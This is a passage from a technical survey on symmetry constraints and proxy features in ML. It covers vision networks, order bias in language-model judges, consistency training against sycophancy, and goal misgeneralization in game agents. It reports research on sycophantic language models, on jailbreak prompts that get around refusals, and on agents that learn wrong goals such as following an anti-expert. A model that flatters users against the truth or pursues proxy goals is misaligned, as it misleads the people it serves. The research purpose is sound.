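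In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object to the scoring. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. The usual test also ignores any answer outside its 16 categories. Their replacement has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Half the images can be recognized only by shape and half only by texture. If the correct category is the network's r-th guess among all its categories, the image scores 1/r. Averaging over each half gives a shape score and a texture score, and texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two. For ResNet-50 this was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures.

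The new test measures how well a network can use each kind of information alone. A network could do equally well on both and still follow texture when they conflict, which is the case that matters for proxies. The balance of 0.49 also depends on which categories the researchers chose.

The claim that convolution makes networks prefer texture now looks wrong, since changing only the training data can reverse the preference. There is still good evidence that networks with basic training on ImageNet rely on small-scale structure more than people do. Researchers disagree about how much of that structure is texture and how much is local shape, partly because they define the terms differently.

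### How aliasing breaks shift symmetry

Most convolutional networks are only roughly shift-invariant, although the discussion so far has treated them as exactly so. Many of their layers keep only every second position to save computation. If a row of a map reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, but shifting the row by one pixel first gives 0, 0, 0. This is *aliasing*, in which detail too fine for the sampling turns into a false coarse pattern. The same effect makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn backward.

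Singla and colleagues state that if the image wraps around at its edges and the network ends in global pooling, the output is exactly unchanged by shifts that are multiples of the product of the layers' step sizes. With five layers that each halve the resolution, these are shifts of 32 pixels, 64 pixels and so on. Real networks usually pad the edges with zeros instead, so they lose exact invariance even to these shifts.

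Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the damage. For an output f that should be invariant, they calculated how fast it changes as the image x begins to shift:

Lf(x) = lim (t → 0) [f(x shifted by t) − f(x)] / t.

If an output should shift along with the image, the calculation first undoes that shift. The squared derivative, averaged over outputs and images, is zero for a perfectly symmetric network. The chain rule splits the derivative into each layer's contribution. In convolutional networks, much of the symmetry error came from layers that reduce the resolution and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which create fine detail that the grid cannot represent.

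They then compared 410 trained classifiers. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more shift-equivariant than vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to relate them. More accurate models of every type tended to be more equivariant. Like the unconstrained force fields, the transformers had learned the symmetry in training.

BlurPool, an architectural fix that blurs each feature map before downsampling it, reduced ResNet-50's error. Larger models, more data and better training recipes often reduced error more. One such recipe relied heavily on blending pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection to shifting them.

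The learned symmetry was weaker on unfamiliar inputs, with higher equivariance error on test images than on training images and the highest error on medical images of tissue and retinas. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Convolution did not protect the symmetry on new data as a hard constraint should, probably because aliasing had already broken the constraint.

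### Equivariance inside the network

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) shifted an image by 1 to 32 pixels and measured each layer's equivariance by how closely its feature maps matched shifted copies of the original maps. Four convolutional networks were more equivariant in their early and middle layers than a vision transformer and a related design, MLP-Mixer.

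This is consistent with the larger survey, which compared final outputs under tiny shifts, because a network's output can be nearly invariant even when its layers are not very equivariant. Tests with whole-pixel shifts also miss some of the aliasing from nonlinear functions. Bruintjes and colleagues found that equivariance in the final layer correlated almost perfectly with ImageNet accuracy, but they tested only six models.

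In smaller experiments, they found that random crops increased equivariance from the middle layers onward. Widening a network reduced equivariance in its intermediate layers but left the final invariance about the same. They suggest that a small network has to represent images more efficiently, which makes it more likely to reuse features across positions.

### Shift invariance and adversarial changes

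An *adversarial* change is a small alteration, chosen by an attacker, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Singla and colleagues show that exact shift invariance can make such changes easier to find. In their simplest example, each image has d pixels and shows a dot on a gray background, white in one class and black in the other. Gray is 0, white is 1 and black is −1.

A linear classifier that must ignore shifts has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. For the white dot, that sum is 1. In an image with d pixels, an attacker can subtract 1/d from every pixel to bring the sum to 0, the boundary between the classes. The size of this change (the square root of the summed squares) is √(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, that is 1/28, and the white dot still looks white. Without the constraint, the classifier can put all its weight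 on the dot's pixel, and the attacker needs a change of size 1 to reach the boundary.

The symmetry is correct here, but it restricts the linear classifier to using average brightness, a proxy that fits both training images perfectly. A nonlinear network could in principle detect the dot itself, but Singla and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer convolutional network with global pooling learns the same brightness rule. Real networks trained on the two images were about as fragile as the theory predicts.

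On handwritten digits, the researchers varied only the padding around the image. With more padding, the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant networks were less robust to attack. Comparisons between well-known architectures showed the same pattern, but those networks differ in many other respects. Singla and colleagues suggest that vision transformers resist attacks better because they have no built-in shift invariance. Gruver and colleagues found that transformers are about as shift-equivariant as convolutional networks of similar accuracy, which makes this explanation less convincing.

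Shift invariance reduced robustness in one synthetic task and increased it in another. In the first, each class consisted of 50 random patterns, and the average successful attack had size 0.033 for a shift-invariant network and 0.113 for an ordinary fully connected one. In the second, the classes were waves of different frequencies, and the averages were 0.272 for the invariant network and 0.129 for the ordinary one. Every shifted copy of a wave is a mixture of one sine and one cosine, so shifting the waves adds no new directions to the data. Shifted copies of a random pattern spread out in every direction, which probably leaves less space between the classes.

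## Language-model judges and the order of answers

Developers often use one language model to grade other models' answers. In a common format, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The intended feature is the quality of the answers, and one proxy is their order in the prompt. Swapping the answers should never change which one wins, whatever they contain. The swap and leaving the order unchanged form a two-member group, like the robot's mirror.

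### How often a swap changes the verdict

Judges often violate this symmetry. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 judges and found that, on average, they kept their verdicts after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and even the most consistent did so 24.4% of the time. Judges can be even less consistent on long texts. On one data set in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the answer in the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs.

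Judges differ in which position they favor. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favored the first answer on average. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second for 794 of those pairs and whichever came first for only one.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. The gap between the first answer's share of wins and one half was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when given the same prompt again, so repeating a prompt does not reveal the problem. A judge with a small gap can still give unstable verdicts, because errors in favor of the first answer and errors in favor of the second can cancel out.

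Norman and colleagues also tested 16 judges for consistency. Swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench.

These figures may overstate the bias of models that normally reason at length, because the researchers turned that reasoning off. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that such models showed almost no position bias when they reasoned before answering. Even a prompt to think step by step helped. On an English multiple-choice test, moving the correct option changed DeepSeek-V4's accuracy by up to 8.1 points when it answered directly, but only by up to 1.5 points with that prompt. But with the same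 prompt in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points. These tests used multiple-choice questions and document searches, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that produce most of the inconsistent verdicts are often the least important for ranking models. If a judge gives a fixed bonus to the answer shown first, the bonus can change the verdict only when the two answers differ in quality by less than the bonus. But a developer who compares two similar versions of a model will have many such pairs.

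### Set-LLM

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) imposes a hard constraint that prevents the order of the answers from affecting the output. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each attention layer, a token's representation becomes a weighted sum over tokens. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so order affects an ordinary model only through the position number given to each token and the *causal mask*, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Set-LLM changes both the position numbers and the mask.

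First, Set-LLM gives all the answers the same starting position. Suppose the question takes up positions 0 to 5 and each of two answers has three tokens. An ordinary model would number the answers 6 to 8 and 9 to 11, but Set-LLM numbers both 6 to 8, and any later text resumes at 12. This numbering keeps the order of words within each answer without putting either answer first.

If two answers share positions and every token can attend to every other, the model cannot tell which words belong to which answer. For example, it could not distinguish a prompt containing "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from one containing "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because in both prompts the two cities share position 6 and the two adjectives share position 8.

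Set-LLM therefore replaces the causal mask with one that stops tokens in one answer from attending directly to tokens in another. "Great" can combine with "Paris" but not with "London". Tokens outside the answers can attend to both answers, so the model can still compare them.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that swapping two answers only swaps the corresponding representations in each layer. The tokens the model generates depend on sums over both answers, so the output stays the same. In practice, computers round sums slightly differently when they add the numbers in a different order. The researchers found no inconsistencies when running the models at 32-bit precision, which takes more computation than the 16-bit precision they used in training.

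They tested the design on multiple-choice questions instead of judging. They converted existing language models, adapted them with about 10,000 examples of general instructions, and then trained them on each test's training questions. The table shows results for Gemma 2B, a small model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Each question has four options, which can be ordered in 24 ways. The third column counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

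| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Correct in every order (%) | Evaluation time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 56.3 | 26.9 | 358 |
| Ordinary model, vote over 24 orders | about 60 | about 60 | 8,621 |
| Set-LLM | 65.0 | 65.0 | 365 |

The ordinary model had the same extra training, so the training does not explain the difference. Across five base models and four tests, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary model in 18 of 20 cases and higher than voting in 16. Its advantage was less reliable for larger models. On ARC-Challenge with Gemma 7B, for example, voting reached 85.6% and Set-LLM reached 83.5%.

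Labels such as "A" and "B" imply an order, so Egressy and Stühmer removed them and had Set-LLM write out the option it chose. That works for short options, but a Set-LLM judge comparing two long essays would need another way to identify the winner. Set-LLM's speed advantage would also shrink, because a pair of answers has only two orders. Running an ordinary judge once in each order may take no longer than running Set-LLM once at higher precision.

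### Averaging, training and separate scores

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 points, and the judge adds 0.8 points to whichever answer comes first. A leads by 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 points when it comes first and trails by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points when it comes second, so the judge always picks the first answer. Averaging over both orders gives A a lead of 0.5 points, which is the difference in quality. The judge needs no retraining, but each comparison takes two runs.

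Many evaluations use a stricter rule and record a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. In the example, this rule gives a tie and discards the evidence that A is better. *DIAL* (2026) describes a third option, which is to fit many comparisons with a statistical model that has a separate term for order. Such a model could estimate the 0.8-point bonus and subtract it.

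Training can instead impose a soft constraint by teaching the judge to ignore order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above their average.

Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. Its sampled verdicts are all right when the better answer comes first and all wrong when it comes second. All the verdicts for any one prompt therefore have the same score, so ordinary GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The new method pools the verdicts from both orders, so the right ones score above the shared average and the wrong ones below it. It also adds a point when verdicts from the two orders agree and subtracts a point when they disagree.

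Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both orders for 25.2% of MT-Bench pairs. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 80.6%, and the new method to 88.0%. Qwen3-32B started at 83.4% and reached 90.6% with ordinary GRPO and 91.6% with the new method. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training on judging tasks.

The remaining order effect can be large. On JudgeBench, the trained Llama model was consistent on only 58.3% of pairs. Training had always changed an answer's place and label together. Consistency fell to 45.5% when Zheng and colleagues swapped the places but let each answer keep its label, and was 79.0% when they changed only the labels.

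A judge can also score each answer in a separate prompt, so the answers have no order. If the scores are r(A) and r(B), the difference between them is r(A) − r(B), and swapping the answers only reverses its sign. Reward models, which supply the scores in much of language-model training, work this way.

Scoring each answer separately also prevents cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge that compares pairs can produce these cycles even if order has no effect. Separate scoring also takes fewer runs, since ten answers need only 10, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. However, the judge never sees the answers side by side, which may make small differences harder to notice.

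### A consistent judge can still prefer the longer answer

Now suppose B is longer, and the judge adds 0.7 points for its length. A's lead is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.6 when it comes first and 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −1.0 when it comes second. The average is −0.2, so the averaged judge picks B, the longer and worse answer, whichever answer comes first.

Averaging over both orders cancels the bonus for first place, because swapping the answers moves that bonus from one to the other. The bonus for length stays with B in either order. Quality and length both satisfy the symmetry, so it favors neither, by the selection rule from the u and v example. Scoring each answer separately gives the same −0.2, and Set-LLM could learn the same preference.

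Requiring a win in both orders would produce a tie here, but it would not remove the length bias either. If the length bonus were 1.5, A would trail B by 0.2 in one order and 1.8 in the other, so B would win under both rules.

Reward models provide the clearest evidence that removing order effects does not remove length bias. The order of answers cannot affect their scores, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that they favor longer responses, as other judges do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 in which reward models' scores correlated with length independently of content.

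Evidence that pairwise judges favor longer responses is mixed. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 percentage points when the lengths were similar. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Longer responses tend to differ in content, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length.

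Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the difference in length between answers hardly predicted the verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. They conclude that length bias has fallen sharply since 2023, but warn that they used only one set of judging instructions. Their result is hard to reconcile with judges that choose the longer response 64.9% of the time, unless the two sets of answers were very different. The size of the bias in current judges is therefore uncertain, but swapping the order of the answers would not remove it.

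The results from permutation-aware training show that a judge can be consistent but wrong. After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 88.0% of MT-Bench pairs and the correct verdict in both orders on 71.7%. It was consistently wrong on the other 16.3%, up from 3.0% before training. Training still improved overall accuracy from 59.6% to 77.6%, but running the judge in both orders no longer exposed most of its errors. Zheng and colleagues did not examine whether length caused any of these errors.

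Swapping the order of two answers leaves other proxies unchanged too. Which model wrote an answer, like the answer's length, stays the same when the answer moves. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, *PRIMEAPE* found that the judge favored the related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* avoided this bias by comparing only answers from the same model.

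Using a symmetry to stop a judge from relying on length would require a reversible transformation that changes an answer's length but nothing that matters to its quality. Padding does not qualify, because repetition can make an answer worse and extra detail can make it better. Length is also sometimes a legitimate sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length but also less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

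### Swapping who holds an opinion

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, looks like a better candidate for a symmetry. The truth of a claim does not depend on who believes it. Suppose a prompt states that the user thinks the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, while a colleague thinks it is 7. Swapping the two opinions leaves the correct answer at 7, and swapping them again restores the original prompt. If the model adds a fixed bonus to the user's opinion, averaging over the two versions cancels the bonus.

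This works when a prompt states two opinions in a fixed format, but most prompts do not. A user might write "I think it's 14" or "Surely it's 14?", or hint at the answer several messages earlier. Deleting the opinion turns all of these into the same neutral question, so the deletion cannot be undone and therefore does not belong to any group.

Weight sharing and exact averaging both need a defined set of transformations, which rewording a prompt does not provide. A sentence has many possible rewordings, and no rule recovers the original from any of them. Several small changes in a row can also alter the meaning, so it is unclear which prompts belong in the same orbit. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that reward scores can change substantially after minor rewording, so models do not treat rewordings alike by default.

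### Consistency training against sycophancy

*Consistency training* is a soft constraint that needs only pairs of prompts that should get the same response. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this method. Each pair consisted of a multiple-choice question and the same question with a user's preference for a wrong answer added.

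*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) takes the model's response to the clean question and trains the model to give the same response to the version with the opinion. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) instead penalizes differences between the model's internal representations of the two prompts, but only over the text they share at the end. Neither method needs anyone to supply the correct answer.

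The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after adding a user's wrong suggestion to each question. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
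| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

BCT changed accuracy on the unmodified exam by less than two points for every model. Both methods left considerable sycophancy, which can happen because they are soft constraints. The gains were smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model.

Training the model on its own responses mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, Gemini's exam accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

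The two methods also changed the models differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the outputs for the two prompts more alike but moved the internal representations further apart. A model can therefore learn to respond consistently while still representing the user's opinion internally.

Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore too much. The researchers used BCT against *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusal. On one test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks, the share that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

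Both methods assume that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested them on models that did not. They first trained open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to confirm users' answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, which made the models accept wrong answers too. ACT then raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average, though its results varied more.

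Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually give unsycophantic responses to clean prompts. The deliberately sycophantic models often behaved badly on clean prompts too, so the training copied that behavior to the other prompts. As with length bias in a judge, the unwanted behavior was already present on both sides of the comparison.

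Earlier training against sycophancy may offer some protection. Africa and Mani also compared base versions of Llama 3.1 with versions already trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models and left it almost unchanged in the others. The researchers recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterward.

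They also tested a proxy unrelated to users' opinions. They trained models on restaurant reviews in which words such as "ambiance" appeared with particular ratings, then reversed that relationship in the test. Five methods that train a model on its own selected or revised responses reduced reliance on the proxy in about half of 173 runs, no better than chance.

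## Game agents that learn the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skillfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

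*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this could happen, and CoinRun was one of the first demonstrations. In CoinRun, the intended feature is the coin, and the proxy is the direction or place where the coin always was during training.

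An agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so its score needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected 59.13% of the coins, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters. In one level it ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

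Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable to test which proxy the agents had learned, since "move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the training levels. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy from the same training as the policy. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimates.

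The agents could learn the intended goal when the training data required it. They missed moved coins far less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger percentages helped more. A built-in symmetry would be useful if it could reduce these misses without such levels.

### What a mirror-equivariant agent would do

No published experiment seems to have tested an equivariant agent on CoinRun with the coin moved. Most existing tests of such agents change something else. For example, *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* adds fixed obstacles to a grid world, which tests whether the assumed symmetry holds rather than which goal the agent has learned. The rest of this subsection is therefore a derivation without direct experimental support.

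Let g mirror the screen and swap the actions "left" and "right". An equivariant policy π satisfies π(gs) = g·π(s) for every screen s, so if it moves right on one screen, it must move left on the mirrored screen. No equivariant network can therefore represent "always move right".

Other rules that ignore the coin do respect the mirror. The table assumes that the character's image shows which way it faces.

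| Rule | Respects the mirror? | Ordinary level, coin moved | Mirrored level, coin at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move right | No | Runs to the end, may miss the coin | Stays at the starting wall |
| Move the way you face | Yes | Runs to the end, may miss the coin | Reaches the coin |
| Move away from the starting wall | Yes | Runs to the end, may miss the coin | Reaches the coin |
| Move toward the coin | Yes | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |

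The last three rules fit the training levels equally well, and the constraint does not favor any of them. It would make the agent competent in mirrored levels without making the agent's goal depend on where the coin is.

The same argument works for any policy, as long as no screen it meets in ordinary levels is the mirror image of another. As with the legged robots, an equivariant policy can take the same action as the original policy on every ordinary screen and the mirrored action on the mirrored screen, so in ordinary levels it runs past the same coins. The symmetry is extrinsic because the character always starts at the left, and nothing in training tests how the symmetry affects the agent's goal.

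The constraint could still make the proxy harder to learn. In an ordinary network, a tendency to move right can come from a single number added to the score for that action. An equivariant network must add the same number to the score for "left", so it has to read the direction from the screen. That is slightly harder, but the character is always visible, while the coin may come into view only near the end. A proxy would therefore probably still be easier for an equivariant agent to learn than the coin. The starting wall is a less convenient cue, because the agents in the original experiment had no memory and could use the wall only while it was on screen.

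Training on mirrored levels would not help either, since both symmetric proxies lead to the coin there too. Levels in which the character starts facing the wall would rule out "move the way you face", but not "move away from the starting wall".

### Goals in other corners

A symmetry can help more when it moves the goal to a position used in the test. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) later found that the same network pursued several goals and ignored the cheese in only some mazes.

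Suppose the network were equivariant to quarter turns. Rotating a training maze moves the cheese to a different corner, and an agent that solves the original must also solve the rotated version. The symmetry extends the trained behavior only to rotated copies of the training mazes, and none of those has the cheese in the middle. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level has the same problem, because mirroring the level leaves the coin in the middle.

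The closest experiment, in *SiT* (Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara, 2024), fits this pattern. It tested a transformer built to be invariant to quarter turns on LavaCrossing, a grid world in which an agent has to reach a green square without falling into lava. The agent's moves were forward, backward, left and right. If these are relative to the way it faces, the correct move stays the same when the whole screen turns, so invariance is the right symmetry. The table gives mean reward over 200 test episodes for an ordinary convolutional network and two versions of the transformer with different numbers of layers.

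| Test levels | Convolutional network | SiT, first version | SiT, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy levels, as in training | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Rotated levels | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Goal in either of two other corners | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Goal at a random place | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The symmetry helped a lot when the goal was in another corner but only a little when it was at a random place. If the start moved along with the goal, the levels in the third row are rotated versions of the kind used in training, and the derivation predicts the high scores. Weissenbacher and colleagues were studying generalization broadly, not goal misgeneralization. The agents with low scores in the last row could have gone to the usual corner, gotten lost, or fallen into the lava.

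### Lost competence and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between these two kinds of failure in a single task. An agent in a three-dimensional world must visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

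In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, and the agent lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. In another, they replaced the expert partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent moved around the obstacles as skillfully as before but followed the anti-expert, even though its input included the negative rewards it was collecting. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random. This showed that it had learned the goal of following its partner.

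A built-in symmetry could fix the first failure, but it has to match what was flipped. If the controls flip along with the view, an equivariant agent takes the flipped action and does as well as before. If only the view flips, the correct movement is unchanged, so the agent needs invariance instead. Invariance works only if an upside-down view can't be confused with an ordinary view that requires a different movement. The robot arm whose camera image flipped at random had views that could be confused in this way.

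Experiments on other tasks confirm that built-in symmetry can keep an agent competent when the scene is rotated. *Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) added quarter-turn symmetry to MuZero, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its game. After training on only five mazes of a Pac-Man-like game, the modified agent earned the same average reward on rotated versions of those mazes as on the originals, while the ordinary agent did much worse on the rotated ones. The gap between the agents shrank when both trained on at least 20 times as many mazes. In *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated robot arm with built-in symmetry trained on objects in one orientation and could then handle them in random orientations, while none of the ordinary agents could.

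Neither kind of flip symmetry would stop the agent from following the anti-expert. Flipping the scene flips both the partner's route and the agent's, so "follow your partner" satisfies the constraint just as well as "visit the spheres in the correct order" does.

The selection rule from the u and v example requires a transformation that changes the partner's route but not the correct order. An agent whose actions were invariant to the partner's route could not follow an anti-expert, but it also could not learn from an expert and would have to find the order by trial and error. This symmetry therefore also rules out the intended behavior, which is to follow the partner until the rewards turn negative.

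Some proxies are easier to target with a symmetry. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. If the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, a network invariant to swapping red and yellow could not use the difference in color and would have to rely on shape. The same symmetry would remove the intended feature if the designer wanted the agent to reach yellow objects.

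No such swap is available for the CoinRun coin. Moving the coin changes the correct route in a way that depends on the obstacles, so no fixed rule turns the old actions into the new ones. Training on levels with moved coins doesn't need such a rule, because the agent learns from the reward which actions were right.

### Choosing the training levels

A little variation in the training levels is sometimes enough, but a designer can't assume it will be. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agents then found coins anywhere in the level. But in the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

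Finding the right variation is harder when the proxy is unknown. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can still do badly at the true goal in that level. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it puts little pressure on the agent to correct a mistake that matters only in rare levels.

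Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and lies away from the corner in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average may well produce such an agent. The paper proves more generally that a policy pursuing the proxy can count as approximately optimal when the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than training's shortfall from the optimum.

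Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels with high *regret*, the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. In the example, an agent that misses the cheese has a regret of 1 in the distinguishing level and 0 in the others. An adversary that selects levels for high regret would keep choosing levels like the distinguishing one until the agent learned to go to the cheese.

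The objective, called *minimax regret*, is to minimize the agent's worst-case regret. The best achievable value is zero, because the agent can see the level and could in principle act optimally in each one. If training gets within ε of that value, regret is at most ε on every distribution of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy for this guarantee, but the adversary must have access to distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

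The researchers tested this in three 15 by 15 grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and the proxy was collecting too many keys. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, agents learned the right goal only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing levels in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some needed fewer. The strongest method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes small edits to them. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it remained robust in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was a distinguishing level.

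Designers rarely know the best possible return outside such simple games, so a practical version of the method uses the highest return the agent has achieved in each level. This worked poorly in the key task, where an agent rarely gets a high return by chance in a level with few chests. The estimated regret was therefore misleading, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. With no distinguishing levels to start from, ACCEL could find the right goal only if its edits could create some.

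A mirror symmetry would not make up for that shortage. It effectively adds a mirrored copy of every level. If the proxy respects the same symmetry, a copy is distinguishing exactly when its original is, so the share of distinguishing levels stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no rewards from levels with moved coins. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared the training levels with images from 50 such levels and produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to the coin and one to the right-hand end of the level. A person can choose between them by looking at an example of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, which requires no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

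## Choosing a symmetry when it is uncertain which one holds

A designer often has several plausible symmetries and training data that don't show which one holds. In the u and v example, the model could fit the data perfectly with invariance to either sign flip, but one of the two invariances forced it to use the proxy. Researchers have tried starting with every candidate symmetry and dropping those that are inconsistent with the data. They have also tried building in one symmetry while allowing the network to break it.

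### Assuming every symmetry the data allow

*Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) starts from a list of transformation groups, such as quarter turns, vertical flips and reorderings of an image's color channels. It requires the network to be invariant to all of them, except where invariance would noticeably lower accuracy on the training data.

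Ordinary training on upright photographs doesn't constrain how a network treats sideways ones. Mouli and Ribeiro use the way people collect data to justify assuming that orientation doesn't matter. They call a data set *economical* if its collectors did not vary things that don't affect the label. Someone collecting photographs of cats and dogs will look for many breeds and settings but won't bother to photograph each animal upside down. If the data set is economical, the absence of upside-down animals is evidence that orientation doesn't affect the label.

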